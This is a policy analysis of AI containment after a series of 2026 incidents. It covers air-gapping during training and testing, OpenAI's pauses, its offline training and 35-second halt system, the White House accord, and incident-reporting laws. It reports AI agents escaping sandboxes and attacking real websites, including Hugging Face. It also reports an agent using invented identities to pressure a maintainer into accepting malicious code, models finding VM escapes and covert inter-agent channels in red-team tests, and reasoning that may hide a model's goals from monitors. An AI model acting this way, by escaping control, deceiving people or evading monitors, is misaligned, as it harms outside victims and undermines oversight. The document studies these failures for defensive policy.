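Training can run offline. Developers can supply packages, as in the hacking test, and let agents practise on stored copies of websites. The copies go out of date, and an agent trained only on them may cope less well with the live web. Training also needs many chips. A report on protecting model weights by the research organisation RAND (2024) cites an estimate that training GPT-4, a model from 2023, would have taken a single chip thousands of years. A developer that puts a system of that size on a separate network loses some freedom to move chips between jobs. But OpenAI has run its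 frontier training without live internet access since its September pause, so the looser kind of air gap is feasible even for the largest models.

Testing is the easiest stage to isolate, because a test is short, uses far fewer chips and has a known purpose. A breakout is also most likely to do harm during testing, since testers turn off the safeguards and tell the model to attack something.

A product that customers reach over the internet cannot have an air gap in CISA's sense. RAND notes that commercial models must be available online almost all the time, which limits how far a company can isolate them. Developers rely on narrower barriers instead. Anthropic contains its products with sandboxes, virtual machines and limits on outgoing traffic. Willison describes a useful refinement by the software company Deno, whose product puts only a placeholder for each digital key in the sandbox.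 A relay outside the sandbox inserts the real key when a request goes to an approved address. Code in the sandbox can make requests that use the key, but it cannot read the key or pass it on.

For a product, "initially default to airgapping" could mean a waiting period, in which the developer keeps a new model behind an air gap from the end of training until testers have finished with it and it is released. This is feasible and gives "initially" a clear meaning, but the model would go online just as it gained millions of users.

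A developer could also sell the model for use on isolated hardware, for example inside a bank or a defence ministry. The deployed model would then be truly air-gapped, but the customer would hold a copy of the weights, and the developer could no longer see how anyone uses the model.

The most workable reading applies the default to the machines on which agents act. These machines would start with no network access, and each connection would need a reason. AI companies could borrow a procedure from the NCSC's *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, written with agencies from six other countries for operators of industrial machinery. Before making a connection, an operator writes down why it is necessary, what benefits it will bring, how much risk is acceptable and what a break-in could do. The operator also considers whether the connection will make the system harder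 to isolate in an emergency, and names a senior person who is accountable for the risk. Where possible, the connection is live only while someone needs it.

This would stop being an air gap once the first connection opened. But it would provide a way to decide on exceptions, which the scientists left out, and an auditor could check the written reasons afterwards.

### What still crosses the gap

An air gap depends on the people who maintain it. The Australian Signals Directorate lists administrators who make mistakes or fail to install patches, as well as "malicious or deceived insiders". Deception is a particular concern with a language model because it can write persuasively to whoever reads its output. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the AI Security Institute's account of an agent that tried to get malicious code into an open-source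 project. The agent invented online identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. An agent behind an air gap could not create online accounts, but it could still try to persuade staff to carry something across the gap.

Results also have to come out, and they can contain hidden data. The Australian Signals Directorate says there are practically unlimited ways to hide data inside legitimate data, so a guarded link can reduce leaks but is unlikely to stop them entirely. A hidden message does little harm if only a person reads the log, but developers now use other models to analyse logs, and a connected model might follow instructions it found there. This is not known to have happened in the summer's incidents. Developers could reduce the risk by also keeping the model that reads the logs offline.

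After offline training, developers move the model out of the air-gapped system for testing and then into the product. The model keeps any tendency to break rules that it learned in training. An air gap gives developers time to find such a tendency but does not remove it.

Air gaps also tend to disappear. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) and its foreign partners report that once-isolated industrial networks now connect to office systems to meet modern operational demands. AI companies are under similar pressure. Anthropic argues that as agents take on work that once needed a whole team, companies lose more by not deploying them, until the balance "tips heavily toward adoption". A temporary exception that saves engineers a day each week will be hard to withdraw. A gap can also be missing from the start, as it was when Anthropic told its models that they were offline when they were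 not, so somebody has to test the isolation regularly.

Isolated machines are also harder to keep up to date. The NCSC warns of "self-established obsolescence", in which an operator chooses not to install updates, leaving a device with known weaknesses. An outdated package server behind an air gap is an easy first target for AI agents, but compromising it gives them no access to outside networks unless somebody later connects it to one.

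An air gap around a test does not stop thieves from stealing copies of the model's weights kept elsewhere. RAND considers misuse of a stolen model eminently feasible because the thief mainly needs computing power, which cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (word fragments) in 2024. By its count, a leading model had leaked irreversibly once, and perhaps twice, by 2024. An air gap does make it harder to steal the weights inside it, because a frontier model's weights take up terabytes and someone would have to physically carry them out. For models that must stay online, RAND suggests interfaces that let staff use the weights but not copy them.

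### Open-weight models

Nobody needs to steal a model if its developer publishes the weights. The Chinese company Moonshot AI made the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro public on 4 November 2026, three weeks after the scientists published their letter. Even if Moonshot had trained and tested the model behind a perfect air gap, the protection would have ended that day. Anyone with suitable hardware can now run the model, connect it to the internet, give it hacking tools and train it further. Moonshot cannot recall the copies or see how people use them. RAND says that securing particular copies of a model no longer has any value once the model is public.

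Containing such a model then depends on thousands of separate decisions by the people who run it. A university or a security company may well follow the scientists' recommendation, but a criminal group will not. Hardware is the main practical limit. Rescorla notes that the most capable models need specialised machines, while the cheapest run on a laptop. Safeguards that a developer trains into an open model may not last, because further training can remove them and costs little compared with the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars needed to build a model from scratch. Rescorla concludes that governments should focus on limiting the consequences of misuse.

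How much this weakens the case for air-gapping depends on how good the open models are. Rescorla estimated that the best Chinese models have historically been six months to a year behind the leaders, though he noted in July that Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, was competitive on some tasks. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, quoted by Willison, believed that even an open-weight model from 2025, with the right software around it, could escape a sandbox like OpenAI's and hack its way through most networks. He gave this as an opinion, not a test result. If he is right, strictly isolating the newest models will not stop people from getting models with dangerous hacking skills. It can still prevent accidents with the newest models. Offline testing before release is also more important when a model's weights will be published, because a developer who finds a problem afterwards can do nothing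 about the copies people have already downloaded.

### Matthew Green on agents that influence one another

Air-gapping does not contain open models, because nobody has to isolate them. Green's warning about a worm that spreads among personal agents concerns a weakness in isolation itself. A sandbox limits which systems an agent can touch, but it does not control what the agent reads through the connections it is allowed to use, or whether the agent acts on what it reads.

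For such a worm to spread, a message must take over an agent, and the agent must pass it on. Green cites evidence from OpenAI's alignment researchers that models will spread self-copying instructions, but he adds that nobody has seen this happen outside a laboratory.

An air gap solves only part of this problem. It stops agents under test from sending messages to the outside world, and separate package servers can stop them from reaching each other. Neither works for an assistant whose job is to answer e-mail. Such an assistant needs limits on what it may do after reading a message, and a model that is better at ignoring instructions from strangers.

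It is uncertain whether the results of OpenAI's test would carry over to a worm among personal assistants. The agents in the July test mostly ran on the same model, had the same kind of task and had training that encouraged teamwork. Assistants from different companies, working for different people, have less reason to trust each other's notes. Some of OpenAI's agents refused to join in even under conditions that favoured cooperation, but a worm can still spread if enough agents keep passing the message on.

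### Objections to the default

Defenders also need these models, as security experts argued in a June 2026 open letter against US export controls on Anthropic's models. Their argument is strong against any rule that takes products away from customers. Rescorla thinks that AI currently helps attackers more than defenders, and attackers could switch to open-weight models while law-abiding defenders lost the best closed ones.

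The objection barely applies to air gaps in training and testing, which take nothing away from customers. Some defensive work can also be done offline. A company can bring a copy of its program to an isolated model and leave with a list of the flaws the model finds. But watching a live network for intruders or responding to an attack in progress requires a connection. A sensible exception would therefore cover defenders who need live access and can show how they will limit and monitor the agent.

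Testers complain instead that offline tests are less realistic. In the test that Schneier reports, the AI Security Institute gave its agents internet access, and in 10 of 122 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol with its misuse filters off. A closed test might have missed this behaviour, but the open test exposed outsiders to it without their agreement.

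The institute later looked for similar behaviour in GPT-6 Astra using a scenario simulated entirely by language models, so such tests do not always need a network connection. But a model that suspects it is in a simulation may behave better or worse than it would on a live network. It seems reasonable to test offline first and to allow a connection only for questions that researchers cannot settle in a simulation, with a person monitoring the run and able to stop it.

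Companies may also fear losing their place in the market if they are cautious. Rescorla describes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as roughly level, so a delay of several weeks could put one of them behind the other two. The delay would matter much less against the Chinese developers if they are still many months behind. A common rule would remove most of the disadvantage among companies that obey it, which is one reason to want shared standards. Without a common rule, competitive pressure is greatest at deployment, where an air gap reduces sales, and least in testing, where it mainly takes up engineers' time.

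In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, Schneier calls attempts at control futile and wants policy to turn to defence instead. Open-weight models give him a good argument, since no air gap will keep hacking skill from spreading. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from a company that was testing its own models and could have disconnected them, not from a criminal with a downloaded model.

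## OpenAI's September pause and its move to training without live internet access

In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would train its frontier models without internet access. This is the closest thing so far to a real trial of the scientists' first recommendation, although OpenAI began the work before the scientists published their letter. The change followed OpenAI's second pause of the year, which ended on 1 October, twelve days before the letter.

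### Two pauses in three months

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the first pause. After the break-in at Hugging Face, the company stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then decided job by job what could resume. For two weeks it also stopped reinforcement learning, which is training by trial, error and reward, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller runs and tests went ahead. OpenAI said it was also being cautious because early evidence suggested that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its safety framework.

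OpenAI said it had designed its new network controls so that one compromised program would not be enough to give an agent internet access. A month later, on 20 September, an agent in training exploited a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) points out that OpenAI had admitted dozens of other incidents since July, but none that happened after 20 July. So this was the first known failure of the repaired system.

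OpenAI had already meant this run to be offline. The agent was working on a search task, and its traffic was supposed to go to a stored copy of the web, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI had relied on what it called a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In this one, OpenAI assumed that the model had no route to the live internet and that the monitors would catch it if it found one. The first assumption was wrong. The monitoring system did detect the behaviour within 15 minutes, however, and a person began checking it three minutes later, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports. In the summer, OpenAI had needed weeks to understand what its agents were doing.

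Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for two and a half hours after the alert. If staff classed the alert as severe, the run exceeded OpenAI's 30-minute limit from August by about two hours.

The published account of the incident may also be incomplete. Kahn reports that Transluce, the lab that traced the attempted hack of the Canadian archives, found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. If it did, the lapse was considerably more serious than a few questions to a chatbot. OpenAI had not replied to Fortune's questions about this when Kahn's article appeared.

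OpenAI first stopped the affected run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. This broader pause was shorter because it started later. OpenAI dates it from 20 September to 1 October, but also says it "subsequently decided" on the broader pause, so some of this work probably continued for part of that time. Before resuming, OpenAI added blocks at two independent layers of the network.

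### An offline copy of the web

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes the new arrangement. Models still need to practise finding information and using websites. OpenAI therefore trains them on cached copies and simulated versions of the internet, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it will no longer train its AI models on the…* (2026). Training runs inside a sandbox, a virtual machine, and a network boundary that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. A monitor checks everything frontier models produce in research. If it detects that a model has reached the internet, it alerts the security team and is supposed to end the job automatically.

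OpenAI tested these barriers by having two of its strongest models attack them: GPT-6 Astra Cyber and an unreleased frontier model. It gave them the system's source code, configuration and documentation, and told them to reach the live internet, break through internal boundaries, or contact agents that were supposed to be isolated. The models succeeded at all three. They found several ways out of the virtual machines, and when OpenAI began monitoring one hidden way of passing messages between agents, they found others. Because OpenAI had told them to attack, the results are evidence of their ability to escape, but not of any inclination to do so. The results are also strong evidence that the barriers were weaker than their designers had thought. By November, OpenAI was running such attacks continually.

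OpenAI concedes that complete physical isolation is not feasible at present, because it needs outside services to run and monitor its experiments. In almost all of these services, the attacking models found a flaw or a wrong setting that gave limited internet access. OpenAI has therefore built a very narrow filtered connection, and its safety depends on how well the company guards the few remaining links. A developer that followed the scientists' recommendation exactly would have to do without those links or replace them with services inside the isolated network.

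### The 35-second halt

The failed shutdown in September showed why a developer also needs a reliable way to stop a model. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job that runs a model and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *Safety*, OpenAI's list of safety announcements, dates *Control Room* to 9 November.

The halt acts on the servers that run the models, so it works even if a program has no stop function of its own. The models' output also stops if Control Room itself breaks down. 日本時事新聞 attributes the 35-second delay to stored permissions, which the servers do not recheck each time. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

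The 35 seconds are counted from the decision to stop, not from the escape. With the September timings, a person who decided at once could have ended the run within about 20 minutes of the first suspicious behaviour. Control Room would have helped much less on 27 June, when OpenAI's responders chose not to stop the test.

### From research to staff use to release

On 18 November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* brought these measures together. The company divides a model's life into three stages, which are research, internal use, and public release. According to 日本時事新聞, both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage.

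OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during research because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. It says it treats this stage so strictly because the models have not finished their safety training, researchers sometimes run them in very large groups (10,000 agents in one mathematics project), and the models take far more actions than people could check one by one.

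When OpenAI gives staff access to a model, the model leaves isolation and can reach the internet and the company's internal messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a large change in risk. Beforehand, it tests whether the model tends to get around security restrictions and replays records of real programming work to see how the model behaves. Once staff have access, OpenAI applies the same filters against cyber and biological misuse as in its public products. It also normally requires a separate system to check risky actions when staff use Codex, its programming agent.

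OpenAI runs more tests before a public release and also brings in outside testers for its most capable models. After release, it blocks some requests immediately and investigates suspicious accounts.

Safety cases are meant to provide the evidence for continuing a run, but so far they are partly a plan. OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the second pause, that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and conceded that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The September run shows one reason for this difficulty, which is that a clearly written safety case can still rest on a false assumption about the network.

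### Comparison with the scientists' recommendations

| What the scientists ask for | What OpenAI had reported by late November | How close it comes |
|---|---|---|
| An air gap by default during development and testing | Frontier training without live internet access; a few service connections remain | Close |
| An air gap by default in deployment | Models used by staff and the public are online | Not met |
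| High-assurance containment | Three barriers, which OpenAI's own models attack continually | Partly met |
| Containment standards from an international body | Standards that OpenAI writes and applies itself | Not met |
| Compulsory reports of containment failures, eventually public | A company policy of disclosing failures where possible and appropriate | Partly met, but voluntary |

OpenAI's policy settles two questions that the scientists left open, the first being which models count as cyber-capable. In August OpenAI reserved its strictest controls for Astra, specialised cyber models and other cyber-related work. The October rule applies to frontier training in general, so nobody has to decide whether a model hacks well enough to qualify. The broader scope is sensible because some of the earliest failures happened in training tasks unrelated to hacking.

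The second question is when the initial air gap should end. OpenAI ends it when a model passes the review for staff use. This gives the word "initially" a practical meaning, but the company that wants to use and sell the model also decides whether it is ready. An internal Safety Advisory Group may check decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process, but neither is an outside body. OpenAI also currently sets its own standards. The scientists want an international body to set them, though they do not ask for outside approval of each model.

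OpenAI's practice differs most from the letter's request in deployment. If the letter's wording covers finished products, OpenAI does not comply and shows no sign of intending to. Even if the letter only requires the machines that agents act on to start offline, staff use of agents is a weak point, because an agent that behaved like those that attacked Hugging Face could do more damage with access to OpenAI's source code and infrastructure than from inside a sandbox.

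At that stage the company relies heavily on monitoring, which includes reading the model's written reasoning. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that research, including some from Anthropic, has found that such reasoning does not reliably reveal a model's real goals. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki told the magazine that the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions.

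There is no evidence that the letter influenced OpenAI's pause or its new policy. OpenAI announced the policy ten days after the letter appeared, but it was already using a stored copy of the web in September and had stopped and restarted training before the letter was published. In *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, Campbell (2026) connects the decision to the series of incidents.

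### What it cost

In August OpenAI wrote that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", though it gave no total. At that time, a significant number of jobs still had to be moved to safer systems. OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. This demand is ongoing, but OpenAI would probably need the monitoring even with a perfect air gap, because agents can misbehave inside one.

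The attacks on the barriers used hundreds of billions of tokens. RAND estimated a price of half a cent per thousand tokens for 2024. At that rate the attacks would cost a few million dollars, though the newest models may cost more to run. Unlike a company of OpenAI's size, a university laboratory could not afford this, and it would have no comparable model to attack its sandbox with.

Lost time may matter more than money. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company said pausing training and evaluation put it at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI argues that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to its rivals, which is partly why it wants common rules. The argument is sound, though OpenAI has an obvious interest in its competitors slowing down too. The pauses do not seem to have delayed its products for long, since it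 announced GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November, five weeks after training resumed. But OpenAI may have done much of the work on that model before the pause, so the release is weak evidence of how well offline training works.

OpenAI kept a few guarded connections and had its training running again in under two weeks, so the looser form of the scientists' demand is practical for at least one large developer. Some people in the industry had expected isolation to be almost impossible. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in October that separating AI data centres from the internet would mean stationing research teams inside them, "in Iowa or wherever else". He doubted that the safety benefit would justify the cost for a company acting alone. His objection applies to a strict air gap, which OpenAI also considers unfeasible, and the guarded connections avoided most of the cost he described.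 It is too early to know whether models trained on stored pages will be worse at using the live web.

### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic acted slightly earlier, but on evaluation rather than training. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported on 11 October that the company had cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Claude had submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions, both in tests and when staff used it. The change goes further than the August rules for outside testers of Anthropic's models, and it too came before the scientists' letter. Ammon News describes it more broadly, as a limit on internet access for Anthropic's newest models. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic does not appear to have promised to train all its frontier models offline.

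Google and Meta do not appear to have announced a similar restriction. Google has not said whether the changes it worked on with Irregular include taking its tests offline, and Meta has said even less about its plans.

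## The White House accord and the case against relying on voluntary commitments

OpenAI wrote its new containment rules itself and can change them. The US government's main response to the summer's break-ins also left the rules to the companies. On 29 September 2026, while OpenAI's second pause was still in force, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on the safety of frontier models. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI.

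### Who signed and what they promised

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* also listed xAI in October, but the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report from December, listed SpaceX. Both names refer to the same signatory, because SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026.

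The companies largely wrote the text themselves. Zuckerberg began thinking about it at a state dinner the week before, according to Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, and then circulated a draft. Huang and administration officials helped shape the text before the White House lunch where the executives agreed to it. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but that neither company signed.

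The one-page text commits companies that train and deploy frontier models to "four layers" of controls. The first is internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which covers what happened in the summer. The second layer is an internal team that checks that the controls work, and the third is an independent external auditor or evaluator that does the same. The fourth is an independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

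This commitment partly overlaps with the scientists' first recommendation, and it applies during training, when OpenAI's earliest failures occurred. But the companies promised a result without specifying a method. They did not commit to an air gap, so a company can keep its models online and still comply if it believes its monitoring is good enough. The auditor reports to the company's own board, and the companies do not appear to have promised to publish the findings or send them to the government.

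The accord also has no formal enforcement mechanism, contains no penalties and creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, and conceded that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Those involved disagree about how much the accord settles. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

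Some organisations that matter for containment have also not signed the accord. They include Irregular, whose test environments were where six of the seven incidents disclosed over the summer happened, and the Chinese developers of leading open-weight models. The signatories can impose conditions on a testing company by contract, as Anthropic did in August, but they cannot bind a foreign competitor this way.

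### The December deadlines

The executives set no dates when they signed. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that a White House task force on AI had adopted its charter by mid-October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. On 3 December its members met the six companies, and the White House announced five deadlines, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

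| Layer | What the companies agreed in December | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 | How strict the minimum must be |
| Internal team | Form it by 31 December 2026 | How many staff it needs, and whether it can stop a run |
| External auditor | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | When the audit must end, and who may read it |
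| Independent board committee | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance | What follows if the company has not complied |

Each company must hire its auditor a month before it needs to have standards for the auditor to check. An auditor that starts early can help improve the standards, but will later have to judge controls it helped design. The company also chooses the auditor, so a developer that dislikes strict auditors can look for a lenient one.

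OpenAI already has an internal Safety Advisory Group and a board committee that oversees its safety decisions, so its main new obligation under the accord may be the outside audit. The accord will change more at companies that have disclosed less about their safeguards, such as Meta. None of the deadlines had passed when the White House announced them, so the signatories have no record yet of keeping or breaking these promises.

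The task force is the only outside body that follows the companies' progress, and it has not said what it would do about a missed deadline. Its political independence is also questionable. Brockman and his wife gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump political committee, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). An administration that opposes new safety rules and receives money from the industry is a weak substitute for a regulator, although the donation does not show that officials will be lenient.

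### The August letter and the June framework

The accord was the third voluntary measure of the year. The letter on cyber defence, which Axios described, appeared on 27 August with more than 100 signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic. It contains no binding standard and mostly concerns the defences of potential victims. Better defences would have helped the small company that several models may have attacked, but the letter did not commit AI developers to contain their own agents.

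The other measure is a June 2026 executive order that called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies give the US government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

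Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice. If the government can take a model off the market, a sensible company will get its approval first, even if the law does not require it. This argument is persuasive for the largest American developers, which had seen what happened to Anthropic. It is weaker for the system as a whole, because a normal licensing regime has published criteria and a way to appeal. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

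Until 11 October, the administration also blocked American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models, although the institute runs some of the most informative public tests of hacking ability.

The June framework therefore has the force the accord lacks, but it applies too late to prevent a containment failure. Government testers see a model shortly before release. Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on a model OpenAI had not released, so a check 30 days before release would have happened after the break-in or not at all.

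### Competition

The case against relying on voluntary promises starts with companies' incentives. Safety work takes time and money, and a company that does less of it can release its models sooner, so a company under pressure may break its promise or interpret it loosely. Outsiders often cannot tell, because the company may be the only one that knows what its models did, and sometimes even the company does not know. The scientists did not make this argument in their letter, although Reuters attributed it to them.

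The best evidence on competition comes from inside OpenAI. Months before the break-in at Hugging Face, two employees warned top executives by e-mail that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time, and the employees said no additional security measures followed. Business Standard published this account in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times report by journalists who had seen the messages.

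The exchange shows that a release schedule outweighed a specific safety warning, but competition may not have been the only reason for the schedule. Some employees had raised security concerns before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026). Commercial competition was much less intense then. If OpenAI also had a long-standing habit of neglecting security, a law that bound OpenAI and its competitors equally would remove competition as an excuse but would not end the habit.

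In the April 2025 version of its safety framework, OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It set conditions, including that it publicly acknowledge the change and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Even so, a developer whose promise includes such a clause could weaken it in response to a single less careful competitor.

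OpenAI's two costly pauses are evidence in favor of voluntary commitments, but their timing weakens that evidence. OpenAI did not pause in response to its employees' warnings, but did after the break-in became an international scandal. Voluntary restraint seems to work better once the public is watching, which does not protect the first victim.

### Late detection

A company can only act on failures it notices, and OpenAI and Anthropic took weeks or months to recognise theirs. Neither company broke a promise by not reporting these cases earlier, since it did not know about them, but that did not help the people whose data the models had taken.

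In late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models had done something an outside evaluator would consider problematic, according to unnamed sources in Mills (2026), *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the company's review had "not been as fast as we would have liked".

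That number is less alarming than it sounds, because it includes failed attempts and some of the episodes occurred in tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. In one experiment, for example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs, but the task was impossible without escaping. At the rate in Anthropic's first review, 10,000 break-ins would take about 235 million runs, so most of the tens of thousands of episodes are almost certainly much milder than break-ins. Mills reports that most were not known to have caused real-world harm.

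Late detection is a weaker argument for legislation than it first appears. A law would help a company notice an escape only if it required monitoring, which the company can install without a law. In September, OpenAI's improved system raised an alert within 15 minutes. The accord's first two layers are also meant to address late detection. But a voluntary scheme cannot easily give anyone the right to search the records of a company that prefers not to look. Anthropic found its old incidents because it chose to look for them, and nothing obliged its competitors to do the same.

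### The company decides what to disclose

This part of the case has the strongest support. Google confirmed its break-ins and OpenAI confirmed the wiki episode only after journalists had learned of them. Meta's promised report does not seem to have appeared. Many of the episodes Mills describes had not become public.

OpenAI, journalists and outside researchers disclosed more cases in late September. OpenAI's agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users and breached an Australian government website. They had also tried to hack other sites, including some US government sites. It is unclear how many of these cases OpenAI would have published without outside pressure.

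Outsiders who find a problem may also struggle to get a company's attention. Independent security researchers told The New York Times they had found flaws that let them view OpenAI employees' internal communications, and others that would have exposed source code and users' chat logs. They said OpenAI initially disregarded their reports.

Companies have some good reasons to wait before disclosing a break-in. They may need to repair a flaw first, or the victim may not want to be named. A company that publishes quickly can also get things wrong, as Anthropic did when it judged its models' behaviour too favourably in July. But these reasons justify a delay of weeks, and under a voluntary system the company alone decides whether they apply. The accord would not change this, since the public could still hear of no break-ins at Google or Meta even if an external auditor learned of them all.

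### Earlier promises to the White House

From 2023 to 2024, 16 companies made similar voluntary safety commitments to the White House under President Biden. Five of the accord's six signatories, all but xAI, were among them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used public information to score how well the 16 companies had kept eight commitments.

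The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. The companies did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The researchers could give credit only for what a company had disclosed, so a low score does not prove that it broke its word. Companies also have the best reasons for secrecy when it comes to security. But the public has little reason to be confident in a promise if nobody outside the company can see that it was kept.

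OpenAI ranked first in the study for documenting its compliance, but about a year later it was responsible for the most serious known containment failure. A high score therefore doesn't show that a company can contain its models. The agents attacked Hugging Face during a test for dangerous abilities, a kind of test OpenAI had earlier committed to running. The six signatories could meet every deadline in the accord by hiring staff and holding meetings, and still leave a badly configured server through which an agent could escape. Auditors would learn more by attacking the sandbox than by reading the documents.

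### What voluntary action has achieved

Companies have still done a good deal voluntarily. Anthropic published its first incidents within a week, though it could probably have stayed silent for some time. OpenAI let outside researchers publish conclusions that differed from its own. OpenAI's disclosure of the break-in shows less candour, because Hugging Face had already made the break-in public. No court or regulator ordered either of OpenAI's pauses.

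Speed is the best argument for voluntary rules. Anthropic imposed detailed requirements on outside testers about five weeks after it found its first incidents. OpenAI tightened its rules for responders in August and had taken its frontier training off the live internet by October. A legislature would probably not have passed a law by then. A law written in early 2025, when models' hacking abilities were far weaker, might also have required precautions that were obsolete by the summer of 2026.

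But a company can weaken a promise as quickly as it can strengthen one, and the accord's signatories took more than two months just to agree on dates for hiring an auditor and forming a team. Events over the summer suggest that companies act quickly after a crisis they cannot hide but are much less reliable about acting before one.

Voluntary promises can also have some legal consequences. US consumer protection law forbids companies from deceiving customers, so regulators could act against a developer that advertises safeguards it does not have. Public opinion adds some pressure. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Both forms of pressure depend on someone finding out that a company has broken its promise, which is where the voluntary system is weakest.

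Several AI executives have asked for stronger federal and international regulation since the break-in at Hugging Face. Such requests can be self-serving, since large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones, but they also fit the argument about competition. Legislators could require monitoring, outside audits and disclosure from every company, and leave the design of sandboxes to standards that engineers can revise as models improve.

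## Reporting containment failures: existing laws and the proposed public registry

The European Union and California already require AI developers to report some incidents to the authorities, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. But the two American laws cover little besides deaths, injuries and disasters, and none of the three regimes requires anyone to publish individual reports. The scientists' proposed registry would be broader and eventually public.

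### What developers must report under existing law

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Like New York's RAISE Act, it applies to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The two laws define a reportable "critical safety incident" in almost the same words. In the RAISE text from the New York State Legislature, an event qualifies if:

- someone accesses, alters or copies a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury;
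- a "catastrophic risk" from a model turns into actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury; or
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as expert help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escape from the developer's control.

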